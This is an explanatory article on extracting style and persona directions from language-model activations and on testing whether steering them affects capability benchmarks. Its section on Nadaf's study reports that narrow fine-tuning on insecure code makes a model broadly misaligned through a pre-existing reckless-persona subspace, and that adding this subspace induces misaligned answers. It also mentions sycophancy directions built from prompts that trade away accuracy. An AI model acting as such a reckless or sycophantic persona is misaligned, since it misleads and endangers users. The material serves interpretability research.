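# Finding style and persona directions in language models, and testing whether they overlap with capability

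## Style, persona and capability as patterns of activation

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers usually shape its writing style through training or instructions. Researchers have also worked on a more direct method, in which they find a pattern of numbers inside the network that goes with a style, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Suppose a model solves algebra problems and repairs Python code well, but writes every reply like a press release. Its developer wants to change the style and keep the skills. Whether this method can do that depends on whether the model stores the two separately.

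### What the developer wants to change

The same correct answer can be given in different styles. For example, a shop opens with 48 jars of honey, sells a third of them in the morning and ten more in the afternoon. How many remain? A corporate reply might be, "Following strong sales performance across both trading periods, we are pleased to confirm that 22 jars remain available." A plain personal reply might be, "Twenty-two. You sold sixteen before lunch and ten after."

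The replies differ mostly in register, the variety of language suited to a setting. Style is broader and also includes warmth, bluntness and sentence length. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, Lambert (2026) distinguishes style from format. Format is how an answer is laid out, including its use of lists, line breaks and emojis. Style and format often change together, since corporate prose tends to use bullet points, but a developer may want to change only one of them.

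Persona is the character a model writes as, including its traits and how it describes itself. The plain reply could come from a beekeeper with thirty years' experience or from a self-described AI assistant with almost no change in wording. One character can also use several registers, as a lawyer does when she writes to a court and to her sister.

Capability is whether the answer comes out as 22. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Seven of them recur in work on editing models:

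- MMLU: four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more that call for reasoning.
- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps, much like the honey jars.
- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming tasks, which a program scores by running tests on the code.
- IFEval: instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.
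- TruthfulQA: questions that invite a popular falsehood. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, use it as a choice between a true statement and a plausible false one.
- MGSM: 250 of the GSM8K problems in ten further languages.

The relevant measurement is the difference between the same model's scores before and after an edit. An old benchmark can still measure this difference, provided the unedited model does not already score at the bottom or top of the benchmark's range.

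### Inside the model

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model common in early experiments, uses 1,600 numbers per token, and Alpaca-7B, from 2023, uses 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately.

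Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this machinery in a way that much later work has adopted. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. Heads and MLPs take their input from the stream ("read" from it, in the usual jargon) and add their output back ("write" to it). At any depth, then, the stream is a plain sum:

stream after layer L = the token's starting vector + everything that layers 1 to L have added

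After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers in the stream at that point.

Since layers only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. If you rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would produce exactly the same text. So we shouldn't expect any single coordinate to represent formality, and researchers look for directions instead.

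### Projection and cosine

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations. Multiplying an activation by this vector coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results gives their dot product. Because the vector has length 1, the dot product is the activation's projection, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction.

In two dimensions, let the formality direction be f = (1, 0) and a token's activation be h = (4, 3). The projection of h on f is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The length of h is √(16 + 9) = 5 and the length of f is 1, so their cosine similarity is 4/(5 × 1) = 0.8. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

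Suppose a second direction, g = (0.6, 0.8), tracks careful arithmetic. Its cosine with f is 0.6, and the reading of h along g is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. To reduce formality, the developer subtracts 4f, which moves h to (0, 3) and halves the arithmetic reading to 2.4. In general, a push of size α along one direction changes the reading along another by α times their cosine. Here the change is −4 × 0.6 = −2.4. If g were at right angles to f, the reading along g would not change.

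### Are features really directions?

All this assumes that formality is a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave it its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is any property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Under the hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. They argue on theoretical grounds that networks compute mostly with linear functions, so a linear format is the natural one for information that later layers use.

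The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some features are directions still stands, because almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues prefer that researchers make the claim about one feature at a time and specify the model, layer and dataset.

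Their best illustration comes from a small model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations, distinguished black discs from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead, they reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms that nobody had tried at first. "Corporate style" could easily be the wrong description of what a language model represents, too.

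Lee and colleagues also insist on distinguishing between a feature being present and being used. A probe may find formality in activations even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. To show that the model uses a feature, one has to change the activation and see the output change. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are less strict about the theory. In *From Weights to Activations*, they argue that for editing, it is enough that approximate linear structure is common and stable, so that changing an activation has a predictable effect.

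Steering methods have developed faster than the theory behind them. In 2017 researchers found a single "sentiment neuron" whose value they could fix to make a model write positive or negative text, and in 2022 others trained a separate steering vector for each sentence. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced a method that needed no training in *Activation Addition*. They ran a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL, subtracted one activation from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. They reported that the model kept its general knowledge, but they tested this with fill-in-the-blank facts and their main experiments steered towards the topic of weddings, so the result is weak evidence about style and weaker evidence about reasoning. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative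 Large Language Models*, replaced the single pair with averages over whole datasets (the difference in means) and steered Alpaca-7B by sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean English. Steering did not notably shift the sentiment of answers to factual questions, but those answers were scored for tone, not correctness, and steering too strongly sometimes produced nonsense. Later work on traits found directions for sycophancy, pessimism and refusal, and by September 2026 Lambert's textbook had separate sections on persona vectors and on an "assistant axis".

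### Why directions may have to share space

A stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs many more features than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued that networks get around this limit through superposition, which means storing features along directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, but they argued that it is tolerable because few features are active at any moment.

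They showed this in very small networks. When five features were usually active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It began to store extra features in overlapping directions when each feature was rarely active. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference for five directions spread evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, the projection on the first is 1.31 instead of 1, because the second adds the cosine of 72°, about 0.31.

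It is hard to say what this implies for style. A formal reply is formal from its first token to its last, whatever reasoning it contains, whereas mentions of dogs are rare. In the toy networks, important features that were always active got a dimension to themselves. If large models represented formality this way, the developer could change it with less risk of affecting capability. But it is far from certain that they do, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

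Overlapping features can still be told apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the extreme case of two features that share a single dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained, while a readout with a simple non-linear step recovers nearly all of it once the features are rare enough. Real layers have non-linear steps, so they can filter out small interference, but a deliberate push along a style direction may cause interference too large to filter out.

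Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, add a point that bears directly on the worked example. They separate the direction along which a model stores a feature (a) from the direction along which something reads it (b). The reading for feature i is then

reading of i = Σ (strength of feature j) × (b_i · a_j), summed over all features j

The reading direction b_i must be orthogonal to the other features' storage directions to read feature i without interference, but the storage directions themselves may overlap. In the example, formality is stored along (1, 0) and arithmetic along (0.6, 0.8). If a later layer reads arithmetic along (0, 1.25), it gets exactly 1 from a unit of arithmetic and 0 from formality, so the developer can subtract any amount of formality without changing that reading. A cosine of 0.6 between two stored features is therefore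 a warning that changing one might affect how the other is read, but it doesn't show that it will.

The same paper bounds the width a layer needs for its features to be read linearly. Suppose the layer must store m features, of which at most k are active at once. With linear readers, a width on the order of k² log m is enough, and nearly that much is necessary. With non-linear readers, a width on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with width, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the width that linear reading needs.

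### Entanglement and where it comes from

Entanglement is the condition in which changing a style direction also changes capability. Siu and colleagues use the word for side effects among safety behaviours, and put a number on it:

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (score after − score before)² ), taken over the n tests that the edit was not aimed at

If GSM8K falls by 6 points and two other tests don't change, the result is √(36/3), or about 3.5. Squaring makes a gain count as much as a loss, and averaging can hide a large drop on one test. The separate scores are more useful for the developer's purpose than the combined one.

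Steering a model's style can lower its accuracy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports MMLU accuracy for two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, steered towards different styles. The smaller model scored 60.8% when steered to be concise and 61.4% when steered to be persuasive, both within 5 to 10 points of its baseline. Emotional and creative styles lowered accuracy far more, and the larger model lost less accuracy throughout. Both models already answer exam questions in professional, analytical prose, so steering them towards that style changes little. A developer who wants to move away from corporate prose is steering in the opposite direction and may not see such small losses.

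A loss like this can have different causes, which need different remedies. The easiest to fix is a badly built contrast. In the two replies about honey, the plain one shows its working (sixteen, then ten) and the corporate one does not. A direction computed from hundreds of such pairs would combine plainness with showing the working, so steering towards the corporate end would also suppress the working. The model may represent the two features separately, with the direction mixing them only because the pairs do. Using pairs in which both replies show their working would fix this.

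The directions may also truly overlap. Even if the pairs are clean and f really represents formality, its cosine with g could still be 0.6. Building the pairs more carefully will not remove this overlap. The developer can steer less strongly along f, or look for a modified direction that avoids g but captures formality less completely.

An edit can damage capability even when the style and capability directions don't overlap at the edited layer, because later layers read from the residual stream that the edit changes. Suppose an attention head in layer 20 responds to formality by adding the conventions of textbook prose, such as writing out every step. Removing formality at layer 15 would then remove the steps too, even though the two directions are orthogonal at that layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed how to trace part of such a dependence. The product of the matrix with which one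 layer writes and the matrix with which a later layer reads gives the strength of the direct link between them. This calculation misses indirect links through the non-linear MLPs in between, so the developer has to find those by making the edit and running the benchmarks.

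## Writing contrast pairs that isolate register

As the two honey replies showed, a direction computed from contrast pairs includes every average difference between the two sides. Suppose bullet points shift a model's activation by some vector b, and nine in ten corporate replies have them but one in ten plain replies do. The difference in means then contains (0.9 − 0.1) × b = 0.8b, plus whatever register contributes. If half the replies on each side had bullet points, the two b terms would cancel. The pairs can contain bullet points, or any other unwanted feature, as long as both sides have the same amount of it.

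Researchers have made contrast pairs by giving a model opposite instructions, by writing two versions of the same text, and by pairing human writing with a model's answer.

### Opposed instructions on the same questions

The cheapest method is to ask a model the same questions under two opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Runjin Chen and others automated this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and later papers have reused their recipe. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, applied it to seven traits as follows:

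1. For a trait and its opposite, such as impolite and polite, they used five system prompts on each side. One of the impolite prompts begins, "Be direct and blunt."
2. The model answered 20 questions, chosen to bring out the trait, under both kinds of prompt.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer out of 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept only answers that reached 50 on both.
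4. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, then took the difference in means between the two sides.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a slightly different filter. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the five pairs of prompts, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced 400 answers. Answers on the positive side had to score above 50 for the trait, and those on the negative side below 50. For a corporate direction, the second condition would remove answers that still read like press releases after the model was told to write plainly.

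The model that writes the prompts makes some difference. *PERSONA* (2026) compared several prompt writers while steering the same Llama model. Prompts from a very small Qwen model gave an average of 8.93 on PersonalityBench, a test of how well a model expresses a trait, and prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 9.60. Both beat the 8.39 from simply instructing the model. But a higher score doesn't mean that the direction contains less of anything other than the trait.

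The recipe's filter has the same limitation. It checks for the trait and for coherence, so corporate answers pass even if every one is twice as long as its plain counterpart. The instructions can also add unwanted content. One of Wu and Henriksson's prompts for sycophancy asks the model to agree with users "even if you have to compromise factual accuracy", so the resulting direction probably contains some inaccuracy as well as flattery. In the smallest of their three models, steering towards the opposite of each trait, including "factual" and "serious", lowered the quality of short answers to school questions. They may have steered too strongly, but badly matched pairs could have the same effect.

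### Two versions of one text

Matched rewrites change the style of a text while keeping its content fixed. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) divided style into seven aspects (tone, diction, perspective, structure, figurative language, syntax and surface). They had a model paraphrase a sample of an author's writing with one aspect reversed, for instance from figurative to literal, and the meaning unchanged. They made four paraphrases for each aspect.

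Tone and vocabulary separated reliably. Structure and perspective were noisier, because reversing either one tended to change other aspects too. This is a problem for corporate prose, which differs from personal prose in both perspective ("the company" versus "I") and word choice.

Tran and colleagues also found that the directions for different aspects shared a large component, which they interpret as the author's overall style. Some of it could instead come from the paraphrasing model's habits, which end up in every direction if one side of each pair stays close to the author's own text and the other is always a machine paraphrase. A developer can avoid this by having one model write both the corporate and the plain version from the same list of facts.

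*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) used 200 sentence pairs for each personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. This matching controls for more than the persona-vector recipe does, but single sentences can't show how a register shapes a whole reply.

### Human writing against a model's neutral answer

No published study seems to have extracted a direction that separates corporate from authentic writing. The closest method is StyleVector, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*. It contrasts one person's real writing with generic text written by a model.

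Zhang and colleagues computed a style vector for each user from the user's past writing, such as tweets. For each tweet, the dataset has an input and the user's own wording. They gave the input alone to GPT-3.5-turbo, which produced an answer with the same content and none of the user's style. They then ran the input through Llama-2-7B-chat twice, once followed by the user's wording and once by the generic answer, and recorded the activation at the last token each time. The style vector is the user's activation minus the generic one, averaged over the user's history. For a user with 50 past tweets, this takes 100 passes through Llama and no training. When the model writes for that user, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations at one layer for every token it generates. They chose the multiple and the layer using a validation set, and the best layers were usually in the middle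 of the model or later.

They tested the method on six tasks and scored the output by its word overlap with what the user had written. On ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of words in the same order, the gain over the unsteered model ranged from 0.2% for paper abstracts to 25.8% for paper titles, with tweets at 12.8%. They left out the benchmarks' email tasks because the data was private, so the method remains untested on email, which matters most for a corporate register.

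Word overlap is also a weak measure of style, because a title of the right length on the right topic scores better whether or not it sounds like the author. In *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with the vectors. A user's history contains the user's favourite topics, and some of that content remains after the subtraction. They changed the lengths and topics in users' histories and measured how much the quality of generated headlines fell. It fell less with style features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses an activation as a small number of active features) than with features taken from the raw activations.

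Chen and colleagues also ran StyleVector again on Llama-3-8B, with a different sample of users and shorter histories. It improved ROUGE-L by about 1.5% for paper titles and about 16% for news headlines, where the original study found a 3.2% gain. Three of them had also worked on StyleVector, so this isn't an independent replication. But the method seems to help, by an amount that depends heavily on the model and setup.

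For a corporate direction, the neutral side is the larger difficulty. A generic assistant answer is fairly professional, but it isn't corporate prose. The difference between it and a real person's email includes register, that person's habits, and whatever distinguishes human text from machine text. Averaging over many writers would reduce the effect of personal habits, but not the difference between human and machine text. Reading only the last token adds another risk, because a tweet may end in a hashtag and an answer in a full stop.

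Other published contrasts are further from the one needed here. In their Shakespearean experiment, Konen and colleagues noticed that the model tolerated less steering towards modern English, presumably because it already wrote that way. The Assistant Axis has professional characters at one end, but its other end isn't plain personal writing.

### Four corporate and plain pairs

The following set has one request each from customer service, everyday advice, mathematics and programming. The two replies to each request have the same number of words.

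| Request | Corporate reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer that her bookcase will come on Friday instead of Tuesday. | Please note that delivery of your bookcase will now take place on Friday, not Tuesday. | Your bookcase won't get to you on Tuesday, but we'll bring it round on Friday. |
| Should I repot my fern this week? | It is probably advisable to defer repotting until spring, when root growth will resume. | I'd probably leave it alone until spring, when its roots will start growing again. |
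| A train covers 150 km in 2 hours. How far does it go in 5 hours at that speed? | Dividing 150 by 2 delivers a speed of 75 km/h, enabling a total five-hour distance of 375 km. | Divide 150 by 2 and you get 75 km/h, so in five hours the train does 375 km. |
| Why does `items[len(items)]` fail in Python? | As list indices commence at 0, the final index available for use is `len(items) - 1`. | List indices start at 0, so the last one you can use is `len(items) - 1`. |

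A first draft of the corporate bookcase notice would probably have thanked the customer for her patience and ended with an offer of further help, making it three times as long as the plain reply. The direction would then partly represent length, and steering away from it would shorten everything, including the working in a mathematics answer. Averaging over tokens doesn't solve this, because tokens late in a long reply follow more text, which itself changes their activations. The two replies in each pair should therefore match in length, preferably measured in the model's own tokens, since formal words often split into more of them. Headings, bold type and sign-offs should appear in both replies or neither.

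Differences in hedging are easier to miss. The natural corporate answer about the fern is "It may be advisable to consider deferring", and the plain one is "Wait till spring." These differ in confidence as well as register, so a developer who removed the resulting direction might get a model that no longer expresses uncertainty. Both replies in the table therefore include "probably". The general rule is to decide how certain the answer should be before writing either version, then express the same degree of doubt in both.

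Topic is mainly a confound when the two sides come from existing collections. Annual reports and personal blogs differ in register, but they also differ in topic, because the reports are about revenue and the blogs are about children and holidays. Using the same request for both sides removes the difference in topic. If the developer must use existing text, a model can rewrite each passage into the other register so that every topic appears on both sides.

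The developer has to decide which differences in technical vocabulary count as style. "Commence" and "start" mean the same thing here, so that difference belongs in the pair. "Index" and "slot" are not quite synonyms, and if the plain reply said "slot", the direction would associate correct terminology with corporate style. The developer can list the terms, numbers, units and code in each answer and require all of them in both versions.

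Language differences can enter the direction in the same way. If the corporate text is all English and a fifth of the personal text is Spanish, the direction will contain a fifth of the difference between English and Spanish. Both texts in a pair should be in the same language, and a multilingual set should have complete pairs in each language. Translating the English pairs may not be enough, because languages mark formality differently. German does it partly through the choice between "Sie" and "du", which a literal translation can easily get wrong.

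The set includes mathematics and programming requests for two reasons. First, using the same programming questions on both sides keeps a difference in topic out of the direction. Many developers would naturally take corporate text from office documents and plain text from a programming forum, but the direction would then point partly from office work towards code, and moving along it would change how strongly the model represents code. Second, register may look different in the activations when the model is explaining a program. Leaving out code and mathematics would also avoid the topic problem, but the direction would then come only from ordinary prose. With both kinds of request, the developer can compute one direction from the technical pairs and another from the rest, and compare them.

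Two of the plain replies use "I" or "we", and none of the corporate ones do. A developer who considers the first person part of the register could reasonably keep this difference, but one who wants to leave the model's persona unchanged should remove it. Four pairs are also far too few, because each pair, including any oddity in it, makes up a quarter of the average, compared with half a percent if there were 200 pairs.

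### One formal-casual pair used in every domain

Matching the two sides of each pair is not enough if all the pairs make the contrast in the same words. Nadaf (2026) ran into this problem in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* while studying emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Nadaf asked why the bad behavior spreads, and whether the model already has a representation of a reckless character that the training uses.

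To look for one, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any such training, write a response under a neutral prompt. The model then read that response twice, once with a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the writer as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in activations over its words had to come from the system prompts and not from the response's length, topic or formatting. Nadaf repeated this with 12 length-matched pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), and summarised the differences in each domain with a subspace spanned by four directions. Two control sets varied style and topic instead of persona.

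The overlap between two subspaces of k directions each is

overlap = (1/k) × Σ cos²θ, summed over the k angles θ between them

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For single directions, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The persona subspaces of different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008.

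An earlier version of Nadaf's style control used one fixed formal-versus-casual pair in every domain. The resulting style subspace was nearly one-dimensional and nearly the same in every domain, which inflated the overlap of style across domains. For example, suppose the wording of the two prompts adds 3 units along one direction in every domain, and each domain adds 1 unit along a direction of its own. The cosine between any two domains is then 9/10, although they have only the wording in common. A developer might conclude from that number that the model represents corporate style identically in emails and in code.

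Nadaf replaced the fixed pair with 12 different ones, including terse against florid. The overlap of style across domains was still 0.801, higher than for persona. Nadaf attributes this to formal and casual writing differing in much the same way in medicine and in code, so we can't tell from this overlap whether persona is just a kind of style. As a better test, Nadaf combined the domains and measured how much of the shared persona subspace lies inside the shared style subspace. It was 18%, well above chance but far from all of it.

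Nadaf's main finding is that, in one model, the persona representation existed before the harmful training and was enough to cause broad misalignment. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout that training reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any harmful training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, and Nadaf ran no general capability tests on the resulting model. The removal may have left the model unable to play any bad character.

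The double reading would work for register too. The model could read the same reply about the fern twice, with the prompt describing it once as the work of a press office and once as a note from a friend. This removes every difference in the replies themselves, which rewriting can't guarantee. But it measures how the model represents the prompt's description of the writer, and the model may not use that representation when it writes.

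### Directions that track the answer label

Some contrast sets use multiple-choice questions in which a letter stands for each side. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed that the resulting direction may track the letter. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They computed directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept each direction fixed and changed what the letters meant.

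Suppose a direction is meant to push the model from "taboo" (A) towards "expected" (C), and the key is then changed so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. If the direction captured the meaning, it would now push the model from B towards A. If it captured the letters, it would still push the model from A towards C, which is now from "expected" towards "normal".

On average over four models, the directions mostly favoured particular answer letters rather than the intended meanings. With the original assignment of letters to answers, steering raised the log-likelihood of the intended answer relative to its opposite by 4.63, which multiplies the odds by about 100. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the old letters was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Under some assignments, then, steering moved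 the model away from the intended answer.

This doesn't happen with every model or dataset. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and the symbols used as labels, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than labels, unlike the other three models. On another dataset, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good, meaning had more effect than labels on average under all five new keys. Taking activations from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, nearly eliminated the effect of the letters, but the resulting direction also hardly moved the model towards the right meaning.

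Multiple-choice scores can also disagree with what the model writes. In a separate test on two Llama-2 models, a published refusal direction produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no measurable increase in refusals in free text. The sycophancy direction showed the opposite pattern.

Using written replies avoids the letters, but a stock phrase can cause the same problem. If every corporate reply opened with "Please note that", the direction might track those three words, and a test on replies with the same opening would look like a success. A developer can check for this, as changing the key does for letters, by keeping the direction fixed and testing it on corporate and plain replies with different openings, layouts and subjects from the ones used to find it.

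## Computing the direction and checking that it holds

Turning a set of pairs into a direction takes only averages and a subtraction:

1. Run the model on every corporate reply and every plain reply, each after its request, and record the activations at every layer.
2. Reduce each reply to one vector per layer, either by taking the activation at its last token or by averaging over all its tokens. Researchers call this pooling.
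3. Average the vectors on each side.
4. Subtract the plain average from the corporate one, which gives the difference in means.
5. Divide the result by its length, so that it has length 1.

Here is the calculation for one layer of an imaginary model with three-dimensional activations.

| Pair | Corporate | Plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 3, 5) | (2, 2, 3) | (1, 1, 2) |
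| 3 | (5, 1, 4) | (3, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Average | (4, 2, 4) | (2, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |

The length of (2, 1, 2) is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and dividing by it gives the direction (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). The average corporate reply has a projection of 6 on this direction and the average plain reply has 3, so a developer could use the midpoint, 4.5, as a threshold and classify new replies above it as corporate and those below it as plain. A new corporate reply at (4, 0, 3) projects to 4.67 and its plain version at (3, 1, 2) projects to 3.67, so the threshold classifies both correctly, though the corporate reply is only 0.17 above it.

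The length is worth recording before step 5 discards it. Moving 3 units against the direction takes the average corporate reply exactly to the average plain one, so 3 is a natural unit for the strength of an edit. Wu and Henriksson skipped step 5 and multiplied the raw differences by 2 for all seven traits, so they made larger edits for traits with longer differences. This may explain some of the variation they report between traits.

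### Which token and which layer

The last token can carry information from the whole reply. An average over all tokens is less sensitive to how the reply ends, but it includes many tokens that carry little style. Wu and Henriksson used the average over the answer, and also computed versions from the prompt's average and the prompt's last token. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) suggests that averages over an answer get part of their effect from the model's state as it begins to write. Steering consistently weakened when a direction computed at that point was removed from these averages. Computing several versions takes little compute, so a developer can try them and keep the one that steers best.

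Most researchers start with a layer near the middle of the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed a layer 44% of the way through each of three models before running their experiments. They scored directions by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example has a higher projection than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). In a later sweep over ten depths, their layer's AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

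The layer that separates two styles best may not be the one where steering works best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out that a layer may hold a concept in a form that later layers must transform before it can affect the output. A probe can find the concept at such a layer, but steering there is unlikely to work. Choosing the layer by its steering effect is therefore safer. Siu and colleagues tried combinations of layer and strength on validation data and kept the best. The final test then needs fresh data, because the best of many combinations tends to look a little better than it is.

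### Two other estimators

The difference in means is the direction along which the two averages are farthest apart. It does not account for how much the replies within each group vary.

Principal component analysis (PCA) works on the pair differences, the last column of the table, and finds the direction v that maximises the sum of (v · difference)². Because the terms are squared, differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose each corporate reply lies 2 units further along a register direction than its plain version, and differs from it by 3 units along a length direction, longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. The length differences cancel in the difference in means, leaving only register. PCA adds up 4 per pair for register and 9 for length, so it returns length. PCA can therefore pick out an unwanted feature even when the pairs are balanced for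 it.

PCA has two smaller problems. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips the component if the positive examples have a lower average projection than the negative ones. Standard PCA also subtracts the average from its data first, and the average of the raw pair differences is the difference in means itself. Adding the negative of every difference to the data avoids this because the average is then already zero. PCA can work very well when the intended contrast is what varies most between pairs. It steered best of the methods compared in *Where Steering Signals Come From*.

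A logistic-regression probe learns one weight per coordinate so that the weighted sum predicts whether a reply is corporate or plain. It uses any coordinate that improves the prediction, including ones that contain no information about register. Suppose one coordinate holds register plus topic and another holds only topic. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the topic, so the best probe is close to (0.71, −0.71). The average corporate and plain replies differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference in means is (1, 0), and its cosine with the probe is 0.71. The probe detects register better than the difference in means, but moving activations along it would also change the topic.

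In real models the two are often much closer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the cosine between them for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range between a pure detector and the difference in means:

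w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ, rescaled to length 1

Here Δ is the difference in means, I is the identity matrix, and Σ is the within-class covariance of the activations. A large λ gives the difference in means, and a small one gives a direction close to the best linear detector. To compare directions fairly, the steering strength for each was adjusted until it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best detector was. This makes the difference in means the sensible default, though applying the result to register is an extrapolation, because the concepts tested were truthfulness and sentiment.

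The one comparison of all three estimators on register is harder to interpret. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI*, computed an empathetic and a formal direction for customer support in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two directions was 0.53 with the difference in means, 0.49 with logistic regression and 0.41 with PCA. They chose PCA because it gave the lowest cosine. That is a weak reason, because random directions would give an even lower cosine, near 0. If the two styles share something, such as the politeness of customer service, a lower cosine may even be less accurate.

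Their outputs don't support the choice of PCA either. Replies from the same model scored 0.0345 on a word-list measure of empathy when steered towards formality, but only 0.0090 when steered towards empathy. The two styles separated best around layers 6 to 10, but the experiments steered at layer 16, which may have contributed to this result. The main experiments used only PCA, so we don't know whether the other estimators would have done better.

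### Four checks

**Split halves.** The first check is to divide the pairs at random into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The cosine to expect from a real direction depends on the number of pairs. If the true register difference has length 1 and each pair adds random noise of length 5, averaging n pairs shrinks the noise to 5/√n. The noise in one half is almost at right angles to the noise in the other, so the expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 25/n), which is 0.5 with 25 pairs in each half and 0.8 with 100. A cosine of 0.8 between halves is a good result, because the direction from all 200 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.94 with the true one.

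Some evidence suggests that this kind of agreement predicts successful steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions and found it more reliable where the individual pair differences pointed the same way. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) compared models instead of directions. It measured how stable each model's activations were on one part of the data, and this stability correlated with the steering effect on another part at 0.89 to 0.97. The correlation fell to between 0.62 and 0.76 after controlling for how well the classes separated.

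Getting similar directions from both halves doesn't prove that the direction is right, though. If every corporate reply is longer, both directions will include length. Directions that differ can still work. Braun found that seven ways of wording the prompts gave clearly different directions that steered about equally well.

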